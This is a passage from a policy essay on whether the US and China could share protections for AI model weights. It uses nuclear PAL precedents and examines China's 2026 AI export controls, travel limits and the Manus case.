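| Checks on hardware supply | Joint inspection | Its suppliers and its methods of finding tampering |
| Vetting against foreign agents | Access to intelligence files | Its sources |

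RAND and the SL5 Task Force have published their work, so Chinese labs can already read about everything in the first four rows. Publication shares the idea without requiring an agreement, as the 1962 speech did.

*A cap on outgoing data* needs nothing more than a formula:

daily cap = size of the smallest useful copy ÷ days it must stay out of reach

A model might fill 1,000 GB but still be dangerous when reduced to 62.5 GB. To make stealing the reduced version take two years, a lab would have to cap outgoing data at 62.5 GB divided by 730 days, or about 86 megabytes a day. Each word fragment in a model's answer takes up roughly 4 bytes, so the cap allows about 21 million fragments a day. This is plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot, so the lab could tell from the arithmetic alone that it should keep its most dangerous model off its public service. An American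 engineer can explain all this without revealing what cap an American lab uses, where the cap is enforced or who is exempt from it.

*Confidential computing* is much harder to share. A Chinese lab can't learn from a published description whether its own processor leaks the key when someone varies the voltage or taps the link to the memory. Finding out takes months of attacks on real hardware by people who know which weaknesses to look for.

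The two countries would probably not be working on the same chips. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the best chip China could buy with a license, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they built their own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Sharing chip security would pose the same problem as a PAL inside a warhead did. To help secure a Chinese chip, American engineers would have to study its design, and would learn how to break into it. To teach from experience with Nvidia's chips, they would have to reveal which attacks had worked on chips that American labs use.

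A joint test could avoid some of this by using a model whose weights are already public. Engineers from both countries could put the model on a server neither side uses for real work, try to steal it, and publish which protections failed. They would lose nothing if the theft succeeded. The test would still reveal some of their methods, so each team would probably hold back its best attacks.

### Riskier development

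The fear that safeguards encourage recklessness has a nuclear precedent. According to RAND, American policymakers worried that permissive action links (PALs) would make Pakistan's leaders more confident of controlling their nuclear weapons, leading them to keep the weapons at higher readiness and increasing the overall danger. RAND compares this to giving someone seatbelts and brakes, which may lead them to drive faster.

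The comparison works best for techniques that make a model more reliable, because an army will put a reliable model in charge of more things. Protecting a model's weights from theft gives no assurance about how the model behaves. But it might remove one reason for caution if a lab had been delaying a dangerous model for fear that someone would steal it.

Sharing protections against theft could encourage a lab to keep a larger number of dangerous models. Suppose, for illustration, that such a model has a 10 percent chance of being stolen in a year, and that shared protections cut this to 2 percent. Thefts would then become more frequent only if the lab kept more than five times as many of these models. But protections against theft don't stop a model from misbehaving or its owner from misusing it, and those risks grow with every additional model. The objection would therefore be serious if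 fear of theft were deterring Chinese labs from keeping such models, but their habit of publishing weights suggests that it seldom has.

### Back doors

Pakistan's worry about a hidden switch would apply at least as strongly to a security device from an American lab or agency. Chinese officials also know about the suspected NSA back door in an American cryptography standard.

The remedy is to share designs that the recipient can build for itself, instead of devices. The US chose its main encryption standard, AES, from public designs. Starting in 1997, NIST invited proposals from anyone, published all the candidates, let cryptographers around the world attack them, and picked a design by two Belgians. China prefers its own ciphers for official purposes, but a lab can encrypt its weights with whichever cipher it trusts. Sharing designs works only for protections that the recipient can build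 from a written description. With sealed processors, the recipient has to trust hardware it can't fully inspect or make itself.

### Lost intelligence

If Chinese labs had better security, American agencies would lose a chance to copy Chinese models, or at least to learn what those models can do. But if the NSA can get into a server, other intelligence services and some criminals may be able to as well, and the US can't choose which of them do.

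Washington could limit its help to protections at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, which would keep models from criminals and terrorists while barely hindering American espionage. China would understand the reason for the limit, but might accept the help anyway because it would lose nothing by doing so.

Contact between rivals also produces intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value safety talks partly for what they reveal about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument helps build support for talks in Washington but undermines it in Beijing, where officials can read it too. The Russian program suggests managing this problem by settling in advance what the engineers may discuss and keeping intelligence officers out of the room.

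### Hidden projects

Shielded rooms and isolated networks hide a lab's work from rivals. Permissive action links (PALs) didn't create this problem, because a lock inside a warhead doesn't affect how many missiles a satellite can count. The US could share access rules and caps on outgoing data, which conceal very little, without sharing advice on rooms and networks. But China can build shielded rooms without American help, so withholding that advice would not keep its projects visible.

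American and Russian scientists worked on a partial solution for warheads, an instrument that measures a sealed container and displays only whether the contents match what the owner has declared. A similar device could confirm that the amount of data leaving a server stays under an agreed cap without revealing the data itself. The two sides would have to build it together because neither would trust a device made by the other, so it is one of the protections that need years of contact.

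### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Protecting models from theft came close to being on the official US-China agenda in May 2026. After President Trump's summit with President Xi in Beijing, Bessent said the two countries would discuss best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. The same reasoning is behind sharing PALs. Bessent also insisted that America was still the undisputed leader.

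Over the following months the agenda moved to other subjects. The two sides held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). A summit in Washington that month created a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. By November the plan was to share methods of testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

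When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterward that the two had agreed no major military operation should start without a human decision. He also called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had moved to tighten chip restrictions again. The reported outcomes include no help with protecting weights.

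Outside experts mostly recommend starting small. RAND preferred to avoid technical matters altogether and discuss risk management, danger thresholds and incident reporting. The US could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations require in some form. RAND accepted that Chinese researchers would discover most American techniques sooner or later, but thought a lead of even a few months might matter.

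MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose a modest exchange of technical best practices on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, without negotiating a treaty or export controls. They want technical experts in both delegations, a lesson they draw from an official meeting in Geneva in 2024 that stalled. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University finds it remarkable that the two governments then let more than two years pass without official talks on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

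Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper suggest in The Wire China that a joint technical working group should begin with open-weight models, because researchers anywhere can inspect them without trusting the developer. The weights of these models are already public, so there are none to protect. But the group would let engineers get to know each other while working on a subject where neither side has much to hide, which by Ding's reasoning they need to do before they can work on anything harder. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommend a similar approach to scientific cooperation between two governments, in which the governments set the topics in advance and the work covers science but not engineering.

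It is unclear who would send the engineers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, and that China divides the responsibility among at least eight ministries, agencies and military bodies without giving any of them clear authority. American and Russian weapons laboratories, by comparison, had done the same job for decades and could immediately recognize each other's problems. In the United States, most of the people who know how to protect weights work for private companies, and they would need permission from both their employer and the Commerce Department to explain anything unpublished.

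## China's measures to protect its own AI in 2026

Engineers from rival countries can share complex safeguards only if they can meet, and in 2026 China made such meetings harder. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) cites a May Bloomberg report that specialists in strategically important AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad.

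China took several other steps that year to keep its AI technology at home. These steps are the best available evidence of how a rival reacts to American protection, because American labs and agencies were tightening their own security at the same time. If the security dilemma applies to AI labs, we would expect China to have taken some of them in response to how American labs guard their models.

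### One Reuters story

In early July, news sites reported that Beijing might use its national security law against AI theft, and that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) and *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models* (Knobloch) are both based on one Reuters story, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026). The Straits Times carried the full text, which cites three anonymous people, not all of whom supported every claim.

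| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| Officials met companies about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models | Three |
| The limits could cover both closed and open models | Two |
| Officials feared that Washington might use Claude Mythos against China | Two |
| Leaking or stealing AI technology could become a national security offense | One |
| New rules could restrict who may fund AI start-ups | One |

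Only one source described the theft offense in Zafar's headline. The commerce ministry led the talks, and the limits discussed might have applied only to future models. Neither the ministry nor the companies commented.

Two weeks later, the *Financial Times* emphasized acquisitions instead. Its two sources said the ministry was asking AI and chip companies how to stop Western buyers from acquiring China's advanced technology and best start-ups (Reuters' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports* (2026)). In late July, a Reuters story on CTV News called the possible limits on access a "retaliatory measure", though the July 7 story had not mentioned retaliation.

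Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) noted that Beijing had published no rule and that the only written proposal came from a roundtable of legal scholars in May. The scholars suggested a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced technology. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive models private or offer them only in China.

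### The October draft

On October 16, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft revision of the country's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, gives many of the draft's thresholds.

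| Field | Export banned | License required |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of models that used at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten |
| AI agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work | Technology that can, for example, coordinate at least 60 agents at once |
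| Hacking | AI that generates and varies malicious code | AI that helps find software flaws |
| Chips and computing clusters | Nothing | Advanced chip design; technology for clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips |

The draft does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that Beijing wants more oversight when a company transfers the technology itself or installs it on servers abroad. The draft therefore does not include the limits on foreign access that Reuters described in July, at least for online services.

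Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is also exempt. Rong lists three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. The exemption covers the published versions of the first two but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. Licensing would be easier, and sometimes automatic, for open-source exports, joint research and Chinese companies' own data centers abroad, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

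The ministry took comments until November 15, but from the first day companies had to register any export of a listed technology, including exports they had already begun. This requirement lasts until the final list takes effect, and it covers selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad and handing control of it to a foreign owner. DeepSeek and MiniMax finished registering within a week, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026)). Two prominent companies are a small sample, but so far the ministry seems to be tracking exports more than stopping them.

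The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, including by AI systems that write malicious software on their own (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). It described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. There is some support for calling it routine. China has revised the list several times since 2001, and Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes an earlier revision unrelated to AI. But China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) called the draft a "clear signal" of China's resolve to protect its core technologies. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told the Global Times that such updates keep foreigners from "cherry-picking" the most advanced technologies.

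The draft is an export control, which restricts a model's owner but does nothing to stop a thief, so it is not weight security in RAND's sense. It is closer to the American rule of January 2025, which used the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and also exempted published weights. China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed that rule on the day it came out (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025)). The ministry objected to the whole rule, which also restricted chips, so it may not have minded the part about weights.

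The top-ten criterion is unusual because it automatically stops applying to a model once ten better models exist. The model still needs a license if it exceeds one of the fixed thresholds.

### Xi's support for open source

Ten days after the Reuters story, however, President Xi urged his audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, 2026). It was the first time he had attended in person since 2018, and his government offered developing countries 5,000 places for AI training and study (Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026)). The day before his speech, Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

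Beijing seems more concerned with keeping hold of companies, staff, sensitive data and unpublished technology than with stopping foreigners from copying its models, since it lets labs give away weights that win users abroad. The October draft fits this policy, but it also gives the ministry some control over future releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly obtained "open-source" rights by registering, which suggests that publishing a new model above the thresholds now involves the ministry.

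### What Chinese officials say about American labs

Chinese officials often complain about American chip controls and sanctions, but much less about how American labs protect themselves. The closest they have come to doing so is the commerce ministry's reply to the joint advisory of September, in which the NSA and two other agencies told American labs how to resist distillation. *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), which the newsletter Sinocism published in Chinese and English, contains three objections relevant to lab security.

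- Distillation is normal in the industry, American companies do it to Chinese models, and the US calls it an attack only when Chinese companies do it.
- By having its security agencies issue the advisory, Washington was "using coercive state agencies to interfere in normal commercial activities".
- American labs abuse their strong position by excluding customers from whole regions in their terms of service.

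The second objection is the most relevant here. An advisory on spotting suspicious accounts is mostly protective, and CISA, a civilian agency, also signed it. The ministry still took the security agencies' involvement as evidence that Washington was defending a monopoly. This is some of the best evidence that a rival judges protection partly by who provides it, although the ministry would probably have rejected the accusation whoever had signed the advisory.

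In July, when American officials threatened sanctions over distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused them of AI "hegemonism" and promised to take "all necessary measures" if they did substantive harm to China's interests. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had made a milder version of the argument in April, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. Xiao describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as gatekeepers who help decide which countries get advanced AI, and asks how to keep talk of security from becoming a tool of exclusion.

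Neither the ministry nor Xiao mentions encrypted weights, isolated networks or staff vetting. Officials in Beijing may not find these measures threatening. They may also be unable to see them, since labs hide their security measures, or may not want to complain about protection against theft while the US is accusing China of stealing. Their silence is consistent with purely defensive measures causing no alarm, but it is weak evidence for this because the other two explanations would also account for it.

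### What Beijing was answering

The American and Chinese steps of 2026 alternate in a way that looks like action and reaction.

| 2026 | American steps | Chinese steps |
|---|---|---|
| January | | Inquiry into Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus |
| February | Anthropic accuses three Chinese labs of distillation | |
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos; White House memorandum on distillation | Order to undo the Manus sale |
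| May | | Travel approval for AI specialists |
| June | Export order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Stricter rules on overseas deals; talks on foreign access to models |
| July | Officials accuse Moonshot and threaten sanctions | Warning about Anthropic's Claude Code; Xi supports open source |
| September | Joint advisory on distillation | Commerce ministry threatens countermeasures |
| October | | Draft export controls |

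The order of events is weak evidence that Beijing was responding to these American steps. Between the White House memorandum of April 23 and the Chinese draft of October 16, the United States took another at least every 50 days. Any Chinese measure in that period would have followed an American one within about seven weeks, even if Beijing had ignored them all.

A better test asks what each possible trigger would lead one to expect.

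| Possible trigger | What it predicts | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Locks on American labs | Chinese steps follow new lab security, and officials mention it | No mention in the ministry's statements |
| The abilities of Mythos | Steps begin after April and concern hacking | Two sources report fear of Mythos, and the draft covers hacking tools, but the Manus inquiry came earlier |
| Accusations of theft | Quick measures that officials present as retaliation | Quick statements, but no AI export measure presented as retaliation |
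| Fear of losing technology | Steps follow foreign purchases and departures, and concern ownership and staff | The Manus case, travel approval, rules on overseas deals and much of the draft all fit |

Fear of losing technology is the best-supported explanation for the measures. Manus, which became famous for its AI agent in early 2025, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. According to Rong, several Chinese ministries were investigating within two weeks. This was before Mythos was public and before Anthropic made its accusations. The ministries barred two of the company's leaders from leaving China and ordered Meta in April to undo the purchase, which was undone in August. Rong says the case played an important part in shaping the export controls, and the draft's registration requirement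 does cover the kind of ownership change that Manus had arranged.

The accusations of theft explain the ministry's angry words better than they explain its measures. When China retaliates, it usually acts fast and gives the reason. On June 22 it restricted exports to ten American entities and said it was responding to a US list of "Chinese military companies" (China's Ministry of Commerce (2026)). In July it placed similar restrictions on 14 European entities the day after the EU sanctioned Chinese companies (*MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on Adding 14 EU Entities to the Restricted Namelist* (2026)). The AI draft came 38 days after the September advisory, and the ministry denied that the draft was aimed at anyone. China might have hidden a retaliatory motive to preserve a trade truce, but the ministry was already consulting companies on export controls in July, before the advisory.

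Anthropic's model Mythos seems to have had some influence on China's measures to protect its AI. *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), by the research firm Trivium China, explains how Mythos could give Beijing a reason to restrict its own labs. If a Chinese company published a model as good at hacking as Mythos, Americans without access to the best American models could use it to attack China. But keeping Chinese models at home would not protect Chinese networks from Mythos itself. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, says China needs its own Mythos for that, and in late June 360 unveiled two models meant as counterparts. This is the clearest evidence so far of a security spiral, and it began with an offensive capability rather than a security measure.

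Trivium also suggests a simpler motive, that Beijing wanted a power like Washington's to influence who got access to models like Mythos. The American export order of June 12 may have encouraged this, but the Chinese talks could have started before the order, since Reuters says only that they took place over the month before July 7. The legal scholars had already proposed their tiers in May.

To separate these motives, researchers would need dated drafts of the October list or minutes of the ministry's meetings. If officials added the hacking entries only after April 2026, they were probably responding to Mythos, and if the ownership rules date from January, those were probably a response to Manus. Historians have such minutes for Gorbachev's cuts, but nobody has published any for the Chinese controls. The record shows that Beijing feared losing technology and worried about Mythos, but not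 how much each concern mattered. It contains no evidence that security at American labs caused any Chinese measure.

### The Chinese measures under the four questions

The answers below are judgments, and they assume that Beijing carries out the measures as described.

| Measure | Acts only on its own systems and staff? | Separate from attack? | Purpose visible abroad? | Acceptable from a rival? |
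|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel approval for AI specialists | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Undoing the sale of Manus | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Treating AI theft as a national security offense (under discussion) | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Licenses for exporting large models | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Controls on exporting hacking tools | Mostly | No | Partly | Yes |

China's published thresholds are more visible than a shielded room, because a foreign government can read which technologies Beijing wants to keep. Beijing's reasons are less clear, because the ministry can use a license requirement to keep a dangerous model from criminals but can also refuse licenses during a trade dispute.

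The controls on hacking tools raise the same problem as the restrictions on access to Mythos. Rong lists AI that generates malicious code among the technologies companies may not export, but the list does not ban building or using it in China. The US gains if criminals can't buy such a tool, though an American planner would also notice that the Chinese government could keep it.

Broader limits on Chinese models would hurt American companies. CTV News reports that these models account for about 60 percent of US companies' use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The travel rule hurts both countries because it makes joint work on complex safeguards harder.

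### How American observers read the controls

In July, MacCarthy wrote that the two governments had similar fears about each other's models and that both were moving toward deciding who could use them. He also wrote that China was moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed, which went beyond what Reuters had reported. The October draft instead offered easier licensing for open-source exports. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, was more cautious than MacCarthy, telling Reuters that Beijing might reconsider open releases of frontier models but that "the bar for doing so is high".

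American trade specialists were quicker to see the draft as hostile. Wendy Cutler, a senior vice president at an American policy institute, said it showed how fragile the trade truce was and warned that Washington might soon retaliate with its own restrictions, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). The same article quotes Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a Berlin consultancy, who pointed out that an export control is usually not an export ban.

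Cutler's warning shows how a spiral could continue even if the October draft was not a response to the US. Beijing said the controls weren't aimed at anyone, and most of the evidence suggests that it mainly wanted to keep its own technology, but Cutler, an experienced American observer, still expected retaliation. The Commerce Department moved to tighten chip restrictions a month later, but it had done so many times before, so the timing doesn't show that Washington was responding to the draft.
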